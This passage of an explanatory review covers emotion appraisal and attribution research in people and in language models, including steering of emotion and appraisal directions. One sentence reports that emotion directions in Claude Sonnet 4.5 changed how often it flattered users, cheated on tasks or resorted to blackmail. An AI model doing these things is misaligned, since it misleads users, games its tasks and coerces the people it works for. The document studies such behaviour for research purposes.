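Rules like these are easy to program. In the early 1990s, Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner used them to give emotions to simulated taxi drivers. Later programs, such as Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch's EMA, updated an agent's appraisals as its situation changed. For these programs, someone had to specify in advance the agent's goals and which actions it disapproved of, whereas language models can work from an ordinary description of the event.

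### How language models appraise events

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), researchers gave language models a character's emotion and asked how the character had appraised the event. All the models linked the emotions to whether the event had helped the character's goals, but they had more trouble judging who was accountable. Llama 3's accountability ratings did not differ reliably between emotions. Those of o3, Gemma and Mistral did, but often did not match the right emotion. This is a serious weakness because anger and guilt differ in who is held accountable.

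Newer models have a different problem, which is that they treat cases of the same emotion too much alike. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) compares eight language models with 72 Americans on 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each question named the emotion, for example by saying "you felt guilt", and asked for ratings on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it needed. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. The models' ratings were easier to classify because they were much the same for every case of guilt, for example, whereas people's ratings varied a lot from one case to another.

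Some of the variation in people's ratings must be noise, since fewer than four people, on average, rated each scenario. But the difference between people and models remained when the researchers accounted for this, and also when they stopped telling the models the emotion. A chatbot that treats all guilt as typical could easily give bad advice to someone whose guilt is unusual.

Developers have also started to build appraisal into their systems. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) describes a model trained to infer a person's appraisals from what it observes before it names the emotion. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts based on appraisal theory to get an explanation along with the answer, but its authors caution that these explanations have not been validated as accounts of the model's internal reasoning. Researchers have to look at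 a model's internal activity to find out whether it uses appraisals.

### Changing an appraisal inside a model

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used about 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The people who wrote them had also reported the emotion they felt and rated their appraisals of the event. One wrote "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", felt proud, and gave the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for *other-agency*, the degree to which someone else caused it.

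Ten language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters read descriptions and chose each writer's emotion from 13 options, including neutral. They were right about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing. The researchers analysed only the descriptions that a model had got right.

The researchers first looked for which layers compute the emotion. Linear probes predicted it from the hidden states increasingly well up to the middle layers, with little improvement after that. They then copied activations from the model's run on one description into its run on another. In the middle layers, this often made the model give the first description's emotion for the second. When the task was to name the first word of the text, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers seem to matter for emotion in particular.

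The work on appraisals used only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Tak and colleagues trained probes to predict the writers' appraisal ratings, which gave them a direction in the hidden state for each appraisal. Appraisals tend to occur together, so they removed from each direction the part it shared with the others. They then added what was left, $\mathbf{z}$, to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \beta\,\frac{\mathbf{z}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}$$

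The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the change, and a negative value weakens the appraisal. At layer 9 of 16, the model's answers changed as follows:

| Appraisal changed | Effect on the emotions named |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | More joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | More anger |
| Less other-agency | More guilt |
| More pleasant, less other-agency | More pride, no joy |
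| Less pleasant, less other-agency | More guilt and fear, no anger |
| More pleasant, less predictable | Surprise in place of pride |
| Less pleasant, less predictable | More fear than anger |

The results for pleasantness are not very surprising, since any direction that separates good events from bad ones would probably produce them. Other-agency is a better test because anger and guilt are both unpleasant. Changing it shifted the answers between the two as appraisal theory predicts. The same changes gave results that didn't fit the theory in earlier layers and had little effect in later ones.

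This is good evidence that the appraisal directions can influence which emotion the model outputs, but it doesn't show that the model normally computes the appraisals first and derives the emotion from them. Tak and colleagues accept that the two may only be correlated, or that the influence may run from emotion to appraisal. They didn't vary controllability, so the experiment doesn't test Weiner's distinction between guilt and shame. Larger models may work differently.

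### Inferring an emotion and having one

In all of these experiments, the language models inferred or described emotions. A model can infer that the baker was proud without feeling pride, just as Maria's manager can tell that she is ashamed without feeling shame.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether such representations also affect a model's own behaviour. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activity to find a direction for each emotion. Then they asked it to choose between pairs of activities. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and strengthening the "hostile" direction had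 the opposite effect. The emotion directions also affected how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. The directions respond to whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may belong to a character or a user. The direction for fear can be active simply because a user has written that someone is breaking into their flat.

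## Errors and biases in attributing behaviour to the person

A manager who wrongly blames Maria's failed exam on a lack of aptitude will expect her to fail again, and may promote someone else. Many social psychologists have held that people more often attribute behaviour to a lasting trait when the circumstances would explain it than make the opposite mistake. The evidence goes back to Jones and Harris, who expected people to allow for the circumstances and found that they did so only partly.

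### Essays about Castro

In the first of their three experiments, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question had told the writer to defend Castro, to criticise him, or to do whichever the writer preferred. The participants then filled in a ten-item questionnaire about Castro as they thought the writer would. Scores could run from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour), and the averages were:

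| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the question alone decided which side the writer took, the essay is no evidence of the writer's opinion, and the two averages in the bottom row should be equal. They differed by half as much as those in the top row, so the students made only about half the necessary correction. They disagreed most about the assigned pro-Castro essay, where the variance of their ratings, a measure of spread, was 148, compared with between 9 and 18 in the other three conditions. Some students apparently took that essay as the writer's real opinion, while others ignored it almost completely.

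Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instruction. In a second experiment, 97 students read the opening speech of a debate instead of an essay, and a team adviser had either assigned the side or left it to the debater. Students who read an assigned pro-Castro speech knew that the debater had little choice (their average answer was 2.1 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom). Yet the assignment again removed only about half of the gap between the two sides, which fell from 34.8 points to 17.6. Having students first write an assigned speech of their own made no clear difference.

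In the third experiment, the speaker argued for or against racial segregation after receiving a list of ready-made arguments. Students in the earlier experiments might reasonably have thought that only a real supporter of Castro would know good arguments for him, and the list was meant to weaken this explanation of the results. The 121 students in the third experiment still tended to think that speakers believed the position the experimenter had assigned to them.

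### The quiz game

In 1977 Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published an experiment in which the influence of the situation was easier to overlook. In each pair of students, they randomly assigned one to be the questioner and the other the contestant in a general-knowledge quiz. Questioners wrote difficult questions on any subjects they liked, and contestants got many of them wrong. Contestants then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than themselves, and so did people who watched. The questioners saw much less of a difference, presumably because they knew which subjects they had avoided.

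A Lumen Learning textbook describes a version in which Stan could answer only one of Joe's five questions, and students rated Joe as significantly more intelligent. The students had seen that Joe knew answers Stan didn't, but they hadn't seen anyone ask Joe about Stan's favourite subjects.

Ross gave the tendency its best-known name, the *fundamental attribution error*, by which he meant that people underestimate the effect of situations on behaviour and overestimate the effect of dispositions. Jones found the phrase "overly provocative and somewhat misleading". Many psychologists prefer *correspondence bias*, and some use it for a narrower claim, that people infer a matching trait from behaviour that the situation could explain. People can show this narrower bias even when they explain the behaviour by the situation. For example, a colleague may accept that Maria shouted because a customer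 insulted her, and still conclude that she has a short temper.

### Inference first, correction afterwards

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that observers first identify what a person is doing, then infer a trait that matches it, and finally correct that inference for the situation. The first two steps are fast and almost automatic, but the correction takes effort. A distracted observer is therefore likely to infer the trait without correcting for the situation.

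Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull tested this in 1988 with a silent film of a woman who looked nervous. Some viewers learned that she was discussing embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and others that she was discussing bland ones, such as travel. Viewers with no other task judged her to be a less anxious person if the topics were embarrassing. Viewers who had to memorise the topics while they watched made little or no allowance for them. They were rehearsing the information that excused her but lacked the attention to use it, which is good evidence that correcting for the situation takes effort.

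However, people don't always infer a trait first. Krull later asked some viewers to judge how stressful the topics were, and distraction then had the opposite effect. When distracted, these viewers took the woman's nervousness as a sign of a stressful interview and failed to correct for the possibility that she was an anxious person. Observers seem to start with an automatic inference about whatever they are trying to judge, which in everyday life is often the person.

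Gilbert also accepted that people can make the same mistake for other reasons. Maria's manager may not know that the figures came late, or may know but underestimate how much trouble late figures cause. Or the manager may know that Maria is in a tense meeting, so see her neutral expression as angry, and then attribute the anger to her character. More time to think helps mainly when the manager has the right information and has not finished correcting for it.

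### Is it really an error?

The essay experiments are evidence of error only if the assignment fully explained the essay. Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul argued in 2015 that situations rarely determine behaviour so completely. An opponent of Castro who is told to defend him might refuse, or write something half-hearted, so a wholehearted defence is some evidence of support.

How much evidence it is depends on how many opponents would comply. Suppose that one student in five supports Castro and that all supporters would write a wholehearted defence if told to. If all opponents would too, reading one leaves the probability that its writer is a supporter at 20%. If only half of the opponents would, the probability rises to a third:

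$$P(\text{supporter}\mid\text{wholehearted defence}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

In Jones and Harris's second experiment, some debaters gave a balanced speech despite being told to attack or defend Castro. Those told to attack him got average ratings of 42.0 and 39.3 in two groups of students, compared with 33.0 for those told to defend him. The students therefore treated disobedience as a clue to the debater's opinion, which implies that obedience is also a clue.

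But the students still seem to have given the instructions too little weight. They rated debaters who had softened an attack on Castro as no more favourable to him than debaters who had defended him on orders, although only the first group had helped Castro without being told to. It is reasonable to infer something about a writer's views from an assigned essay, but the students probably inferred too much. The size of the error is unknown, because the experimenters did not measure how many opponents of Castro would have written a convincing defence of him.

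A related objection is that a mistake in a laboratory may come from a habit that works well elsewhere. The personality psychologist Funder argued in 1987 that experiments on error reveal how people judge but do not show that they judge badly in ordinary life. Ross's quiz assigned the role of quizmaster at random, but elsewhere people who set difficult quiz questions usually do know a lot. Seymour Epstein reported in 1986 that people's estimates of how strongly different behaviours go together closely followed the actual correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overestimate the influence of traits.

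### Culture and replication

Most of the early participants were American students, and people elsewhere do not always explain behaviour in the same way. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Hindus in India referred to circumstances more often than Americans did, most clearly among adults. The cultural difference is smaller for the narrower correspondence bias. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett showed in 1998 that Koreans, like Americans, inferred writers' opinions from essays even when the position had been assigned. However, first writing an essay under the same constraints weakened this inference among the Koreans but not among the Americans. Writing their own speech had not weakened it among the Duke students in the second Castro experiment either.

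The essay result is easy to reproduce. Over more than 20 years, most Carleton College students who rated essays on school vouchers believed that the writers favoured the side their instructor had assigned them. According to the college's teaching guide *Possible Explanations*, other researchers had repeated the finding for over 30 years and with attitudes towards subjects other than Castro. The evidence is much more mixed for the broader claim that people generally prefer to explain other people's behaviour by disposition.

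### Explaining oneself and explaining others

The *actor–observer asymmetry*, which Jones and Nisbett proposed in 1971, is part of that broader claim. They thought people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by the person. This sounds plausible. For example, Maria knows she spent Thursday waiting for the sales figures, while her manager sees only that she has no report.

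Textbooks treated the asymmetry as well established until Malle pooled 173 published studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006). The average effect sizes ranged from *d* = −0.016 to *d* = 0.095, depending on the measure. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Even at the top of that range, the average observer would give more weight to the person than about 54% of actors do, where 50% would mean no difference. When Malle corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect was zero.

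An average of zero can hide effects that cancel out. Malle found the expected asymmetry for negative events and the opposite one for positive events. It also appeared when the actor seemed highly unusual, when the events were hypothetical, when the actor and observer knew each other well, and when researchers coded explanations that people had given in their own words. He concluded that the evidence doesn't support the version of the fundamental attribution error in which observers prefer dispositional explanations, but that it leaves open the version in which they infer traits too readily. (In his own theory, actors and observers differ mainly in how they use reasons.)

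The reversal between good and bad events looks like the *self-serving bias*, in which people credit themselves for successes and blame failures on something else. This bias is much larger, with an average *d* of 0.96 across the 266 studies that Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled in 2004. It was 1.05 in American samples but only 0.30 in Asian ones. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a later meta-analysis by Allen and colleagues of 69 studies of athletes found a more moderate bias that depended on conditions.

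Dale Miller and Michael Ross pointed out in 1975 that the self-serving bias, despite its name, doesn't require people to be protecting their self-esteem. People usually intend and expect to succeed. When they do, the result fits their plan and effort, and when they fail, it is reasonable to look for something that got in the way. If Maria has passed nine exams and then fails the tenth, it is sensible for her to suspect first that the exam was bad.

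### A broad test of bias in language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models, all now outdated, for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error and the self-serving bias. It used 1,000 tests for each bias, set in 200 business management situations.

Each test of the fundamental attribution error described a controversial action in two versions. In one version the model had performed the action, and in the other someone else had. Both versions offered the same dispositional and situational explanations, and the model answered on a seven-point scale. The score could range from −1 to 1. It was highest when the model explained its own action by the situation and the other person's by disposition, and zero when it gave the same answer in both versions.

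GPT-4o averaged 0.18. This is a small shift, since changing an answer from 4 to 5 gives a score of 0.2 under the formula that most of the 30 tests used.

Despite its name, the test measures the actor–observer asymmetry, which Malle found to be near zero in people overall. A small positive score might still be humanlike, since controversial actions are probably mostly negative events. But a model that ignored the situation every time and attributed actions to character as both actor and observer would score zero. Repeating Jones and Harris's experiment would require showing a model some essays whose writers chose their side and others whose writers were assigned one, then measuring how much the assignment reduces the difference in the attitudes the model attributes to writers on the two sides.

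Switching the role from observer to actor also changes less for a language model than for a person. Maria knows things about her own delay that her manager never saw. A model gets no more information from "you did this" than from "a colleague did this", so any difference in its answers can only come from the wording.

To test for self-serving bias, Malberg and colleagues told the model that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far internal factors explained the result. GPT-4o scored 0.59, so it took much more credit for success than blame for failure. The test did not ask about anyone else's results, so a model that explained everybody's successes by ability and failures by bad luck would get the same score without favouring itself.

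### Talent or luck?

A language model that helps assess students or job applicants may explain the same result differently for different people. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with about 140,000 prompts. GPT-4o wrote 400 short descriptions of successes and failures in ten areas of life, from education and sports to law, and two graduate students checked them. In one, a woman wins a national maths competition. The model being tested then chooses between four reasons based on Weiner's causes: she practised for months, she has a natural gift, the questions were easy for her, or she was lucky with the questions.

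The researchers varied the person's name and stated identity. They used six racial or ethnic groups, six religions and 15 national or regional groups, each with men's and women's names. The three settings were:

| Setting | What the model reads | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Single actor | One person succeeds or fails | Internal and external reasons for that person's result |
| Actor–actor | Two people have results to explain | The first person's score alone and beside the second person |
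| Actor–observer | A second person gives a reason for the first person's result | The score with and without that reason, and with and without the second person's identity |

The scores come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the four reasons. If a model gives the internal reasons (effort and ability) a total of 70% and the external ones 30%, the difference is 40 percentage points. The researchers converted such differences into an effect size, *d*, and subtracted one *d* from another to measure the influence of the second person.

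The study tested three older open-weight models, Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the single-person setting, Qwen and Llama relied most on effort and least on task difficulty, while Aya relied least on ability. Between 78% and 89% of the tests in this setting were statistically significant after a standard correction for running many tests. These percentages do not show that the models treated groups differently, because each test compared one group's score with a fixed value, not with another group's score. A model that explained everyone's success by effort could produce the same percentages while treating all groups alike.

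The actor–actor setting shows more about unequal treatment. When a second person had the same result, Aya and Llama gave more internal reasons for the first person's successes and failures. Qwen gave more internal reasons for failures but more external ones for successes, particularly for East Asian people. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give people less credit for success and more blame for failure when two identities appear together. This describes Qwen well, but Aya and Llama gave more credit for success as well as more blame for failure.

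In direct comparisons, the differences were close to zero between two people of the same gender and larger between a man and a woman. For example, the success of East Asian and Middle Eastern men was attributed to external causes more often than that of Hispanic women. The results don't all favour groups usually seen as privileged. White people's success was attributed more to internal causes in several areas, but so was their failure.

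The actor–observer setting tests whether a model changes its explanation after being given someone else's, and whether that person's identity matters. The model was neither of the two people, so this is not the asymmetry that Malle reviewed. Naming the identity generally shifted the answers, but the study's analyses differ on which model it affected most. In one, identity had a larger effect on Qwen and Llama than on Aya. In another, which compared the effect of identity with that of the stated reason alone, identity had the largest effect on Aya when the outcome was a success.

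Model size had a more consistent effect. As the Llama models increased from 1 billion to 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the preferred reasons shifted from external to internal. The shift was similar across race, religion and nationality, so it probably reflects a general change in how the models explain results rather than a growing bias against particular groups.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from the scores. Several descriptions of failure hint at the cause, such as one about a student who forgot to submit her essay, so comparisons between areas of life or between success and failure partly reflect the wording. Comparisons between identities avoid this problem because every group gets the same descriptions. Small rewordings also change some answers. When the researchers changed "X, a [identity]" to "X, who is [identity]", Llama gave the same answer in 80% to 99%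 of cases, depending on the nationality and topic.

The scores also combine effort with ability, which is a more serious limitation. If a model explained men's successes by talent and women's by hard work, both explanations would count as fully internal and the difference would not appear in the scores. Yet in Weiner's theory these causes lead to different expectations, and the difference would matter to an employer looking for talent. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people given the same short descriptions would have treated the groups more equally.

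### Copying a bias and having its mechanism

People write down their attributions in school reports, job references and online arguments, and a language model learns from such text. It can learn that "late" often appears near "lazy", and its answers might then resemble correspondence bias even if it doesn't infer a trait from behaviour and then fail to correct for the situation, as a person might. Many textbooks also describe the classic experiments, so a model given an essay about Castro may recognise the study and give the textbook answer.

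Gilbert's account suggests a way to test whether a model has only copied the human bias or shares the mechanism behind it. If a model has something like the human mechanism, interfering with its reasoning should increase trait inferences mostly when the situation explains the behaviour. In a loosely similar result, Dettki and colleagues found that irrelevant text weakened discounting in many models and that step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. But their questions were about topics such as the economy and the weather, not people's characters, and distraction can impair reasoning in systems that work in very different ways.

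Evidence from inside a model would be more convincing. A probe might detect a trait inference in the hidden states that weakens in later layers when the story includes a constraint. If preventing that weakening made the model attribute the behaviour to the person again, researchers would have good reason to describe the process as inference followed by correction. Malberg and colleagues scored only the models' choices, and Raj and colleagues only the probabilities of the answers, so neither study can show whether the models carry out this process or only reproduce the patterns it leaves in text.

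When a model wrongly puts an applicant's success down to luck, the remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Longer reasoning should help if the model has not fully corrected for the situation, but if it has learned to associate a group with luck, it may just produce a more persuasive argument for the same answer. Raj and colleagues suggest having the model explain a result with the person's identity hidden, then again with it restored, and comparing the two explanations. This could catch unequal treatment of groups whatever its cause, but it would miss a model that blames everyone's failures on their character.

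## Explaining deliberate actions by reasons

Raj and colleagues put effort and ability in the same category because both lie in the person. But people choose how hard to try, usually for a reason. The psychologist Bertram Malle objects that the division between person and situation hides this difference. In his theory, people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. They mostly explain behaviour they judge intentional by the agent's reasons, and look for the causes of behaviour they judge unintentional.

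*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) gives the example of a student, Anne, who studied all night because she wanted to do well and was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The person–situation scheme treats these two explanations alike because both cite the same desire. They differ in that Anne decided to study in order to do well but did not decide to be nervous.

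The scheme also does not distinguish between different kinds of explanation for the same act. Suppose a woman yells at a boy. One neighbour says she yelled because he broke her window, and another says it was because of the heat. Both cite the situation, but the woman had the broken window in mind when she yelled, whereas the heat probably just shortened her temper.

### What makes an act intentional

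In 1997 Malle and Joshua Knobe identified five conditions that people expect an intentional act to meet. The agent wants some outcome, believes the act will bring it about, and intends to perform the act. The agent is also aware of performing it and has the skill to do it reliably. If Maria holds back her report to protest her workload, she meets all five. A beginner who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it lacks only the skill, but that is enough to make people doubt that she hit it intentionally.

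Wanting something differs from intending to do it. *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001) describes Brian, who talks to his friends about marrying Lisa, writes about it in his diary and glows whenever marriage comes up. Lisa can see that he likes the idea, but she can't tell how serious he is about proposing.

Malle's theory depends on people agreeing fairly well about which acts are intentional, since that judgment determines which kind of explanation they give. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first of the 1997 experiments found that people share an understanding of intentionality and apply it consistently.

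### Four ways to explain a late report

Suppose Maria delivers Friday's report on Monday. Her colleagues could explain this in four ways:

| Kind of explanation | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why she chose to wait | She wanted to check the figures |
| Background of the reason | How she came to have that reason | She is a perfectionist |
| Enabling factor | How she managed to do what she intended | She had her laptop at home over the weekend |
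| Cause | Why she was late without meaning to be | She misread the deadline |

In the first three examples, we assume that Maria decided to finish the report over the weekend, and in the last, that she was late by accident.

Reasons are easy to confuse with their background, which Malle calls the *causal history of reasons*. A reason has to be something the agent had in mind, and it has to make the act sensible from the agent's point of view. It would be odd to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had painted her room if she didn't know he had. The background doesn't have to meet either condition. In Knobe and Malle's example, Jessie punishes her son for breaking a window. She may well have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him. Her tyrannical character may also help explain the punishment, even though she certainly didn't reason that she should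 punish him because she was a tyrant.

The background can also lie outside the person. A man may work 14 hours a day because that is normal where he lives, without considering the norm.

A reason can be a desire or a belief, and the speaker can word it in different ways. "Maria waited because the figures were wrong" and "Maria waited because she thought the figures were wrong" give the same reason, but the first speaker seems to agree with Maria about the figures, while the second leaves open whether she was right.

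### What actors and observers say

These distinctions led Malle and colleagues to predict differences between actors and observers that the older scheme can't describe. In nine studies with more than 1,300 participants, people explained their own and other people's behaviour in their own words, and coders sorted about 8,000 explanations. The pooled differences were:

| Compared with observers, actors give | Effect size (*d*) |
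|---|---|
| More reasons and less background | 0.69 |
| More beliefs and fewer desires as reasons | 0.40 |
| More beliefs without "I thought" or a similar phrase | 0.45 |
| More situational and fewer personal explanations | 0.03 |
| Fewer explanations by traits | 0.09 |

The last two rows show the effects that the traditional account predicts, and neither differs reliably from zero. A *d* of 0.69 means that the average actor leaned towards reasons more than about 75% of observers did. In the first study, for example, actors gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 background explanations for each intentional act, while observers gave 0.70 and 1.14.

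Actors can often remember why they did something, while observers have to guess. But observers who knew the actor well didn't favour reasons any more than strangers did, so ignorance can't fully explain why observers give fewer reasons than actors. In a small study with 29 pairs, strangers told to make the actor look good gave 1.81 reasons per act, about as many as the actors themselves, while strangers without that instruction gave 1.04. Observers can apparently come up with reasons when they try, although a count of reasons doesn't show whether they guessed the right ones.

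Of all the explanations, 44% gave the agent's reasons, 23% mentioned thoughts or feelings in some other role, and only 5% mentioned a stable trait. Malle and colleagues conclude that people are "mentalists", who explain behaviour by what is in the agent's mind, and that psychologists were wrong to see them as preoccupied with character. The figures don't rule out correspondence bias, because an observer can form an opinion of someone's character without mentioning it. The pattern would also be more convincing if other research groups found it, and if it held outside North America, where all the participants lived.

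### Robots and self-driving cars

When asked why a robot turned left, an engineer may describe its sensors and planning software, while a bystander is more likely to say that the robot wanted to get to the door. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the bystander's approach the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do.

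In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain the behaviour of robots and of other people. Participants used the same kinds of explanation for both, though in somewhat different proportions. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke also found that people interpreted the two in much the same way, in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017). Thellman and de Graaf therefore recommend, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, that robots give reasons for their intentional actions and causes for their accidents. For example, a robot that accidentally drops a cup should say that its gripper slipped. To follow this advice, a robot must distinguish its intentional actions from its accidents.

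In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues tested which explanations people give and prefer for cars' behavior. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, just before a child appears from behind a truck.

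Each of 54 Americans watched seven animations and responded to four prompts about the blue car. Here are some of the better answers for the car that stops for pedestrians, with the average rating that other people gave them out of 5:

| Type | What the prompt asked for | Answer, in brief | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the car did | It turned right and waited for people to cross | Not rated |
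| Purpose (*teleological*) | Why it took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced it | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was sharp | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would make it act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up | 4.33 |

Even among answers to a prompt for only a description, 38% contained words that implied a purpose, such as "in order to" or "waited to".

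Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations of the other three types. Each explanation's quality score was the average of its ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. Answers to the purpose and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people given the counterfactual prompt weren't asked why the car had acted as it did.

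Raters also judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whichever prompt had produced the explanation, this was the best predictor of both quality and trust, ahead of references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. But the same people rated purpose and quality in one sitting, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it higher ratings on everything.

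Half of the writers read that the blue car was self-driving and half read only that it was a car. Raters showed no detectable difference in how much purpose they saw in the two groups' explanations or in how good they thought the explanations were. Gyevnar and colleagues infer that people are equally happy to explain human and automated driving by goals. The result supports this for the writers but is weaker evidence about the raters, because the questions they answered about quality and trust always called the vehicle a self-driving car.

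### How listeners complete an explanation

If people understand machines through goals and beliefs, they may read these into an explanation that doesn't mention them. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues used Malle's distinctions to work out where such misunderstandings come from. Their main example is a self-driving car. Debris on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drove at 50. It then hit a bump it couldn't detect, left the road and crashed into a wall.

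In their analysis, a full explanation of the crash needs to cover:

- *The internal representation*, or how the car took the world to be. It registered a limit of 50 and a rule to stay within the limit. This plays the part of a reason.
- *The causes of that representation*: the sign, the camera and the debris.
- *External causes*, which affected the outcome without changing how the car represented the road. Here that is the bump.
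- *Contrast cases*, which show what difference a cause made. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

Most explanation methods supply only some of these. *Feature attribution*, for example, highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the output. If it highlights the speed sign in the crash, an investigator may well conclude that the car read the limit correctly and ignored it, but the highlighting shows only that the sign influenced the output. An engineer who accepts this conclusion will look for a fault in how the car obeys limits and miss the dirty camera.

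Jacovi and colleagues demonstrate the problem on simpler systems. In one example, a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume that the program responds to nationalities and would treat "Indian" the same way, while another may assume that it responds to types of food and would treat "fish" the same way. The highlighting fits both assumptions, so at least one of the readers could be wrong about how the program will treat other reviews.

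Other methods, such as *concept attribution*, have the opposite gap. They report what the system represented but not what caused it to do so. If concept attribution shows that "whiskers" helped a program classify a cat as a carnivore, people will naturally assume that the program detected the whiskers in the photograph. But it may have responded to long grass instead, in which case it will also detect "whiskers" in photographs of grassy fields with no cat.

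A third method identifies the training example that most influenced a decision. If a picture of a tiger influenced the program to classify a cat as a carnivore, people will look for what the two animals have in common. If the program wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and the method identifies the same picture, people may instead look for how the lion and the tiger differ.

Jacovi and colleagues propose covering all the parts and letting people test their understanding on new cases. They count an explanation as successful if further observation does not contradict the listener's picture of the system. By this definition, a faithful explanation is helpful but not strictly necessary. That seems too lenient for a car, because someone who only ever sees it with a clean camera could hold a badly mistaken picture for years. Jacovi and colleagues accept that success depends on how hard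 people look for contradictions, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much looking is enough. They did not test any listeners, so it is unknown how often people fill the gaps wrongly.

### Crediting a machine with beliefs

Explaining a machine by reasons may lead people to think that it has beliefs it lacks. In an experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video in which a person distracted a humanoid robot called Pepper and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking away. Nineteen percent of the viewers explained the robot's behavior by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on beliefs about objects and have no working understanding of other minds. The viewers who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation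 task, so the mistake can affect how people deal with a robot.

Knowing about AI doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and others in which computer science students, like people with no training, read human-like thinking into AI systems from the explanations they saw.

The usual reply is that people can talk about a machine's beliefs without meaning it literally. Someone who complains that a laptop won't talk to the printer doesn't think the laptop has decided not to. Datteri (2025) points out that, in Dennett's framework, people can ascribe beliefs to a robot without thinking those beliefs really exist. For Dennett, the ascription is useful if it lets people predict what the robot will do. Datteri also notes that few researchers have set out to study whether people think the beliefs are real.

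That reply works better for some beliefs than others. A viewer who thinks Pepper believes the ball is still under the blue cup will expect it to look there, and will be right if the robot goes by what it last saw. But if viewers think Pepper knows about the trick, they will expect it to be wary of the person who played it, and they will probably be wrong. So even if nobody means these ascriptions literally, designers still have to discourage the ones that lead people to predict the robot's behavior badly.

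Goals can predict behaviour well because they stay the same when circumstances change. A driver who wants to get home will find another route if the usual road is closed, and so will a self-driving car with a destination. But goals are much less useful for predicting failures. In the crash example, the car's goal was to keep to the speed limit, and nobody could have predicted from that goal that it would pass a 20 km/h sign at 50 km/h. Gyevnar and colleagues measured only how good explanations seemed, not whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do.

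They also warn that a company could describe an accident as though the car had made its own choice, to draw attention away from its designers. One way to avoid this is to state the purpose and say whose it is. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that someone refused a loan may want to hear about the bank's financial aims as well as the factors in its statistical model. A carmaker could similarly say that its engineers designed the car to stop for pedestrians. It is hard to tell from the study whether people would find this as satisfying, because the raters judged only how far an explanation referred to the car's goals.

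## Causes implied by the choice of verb

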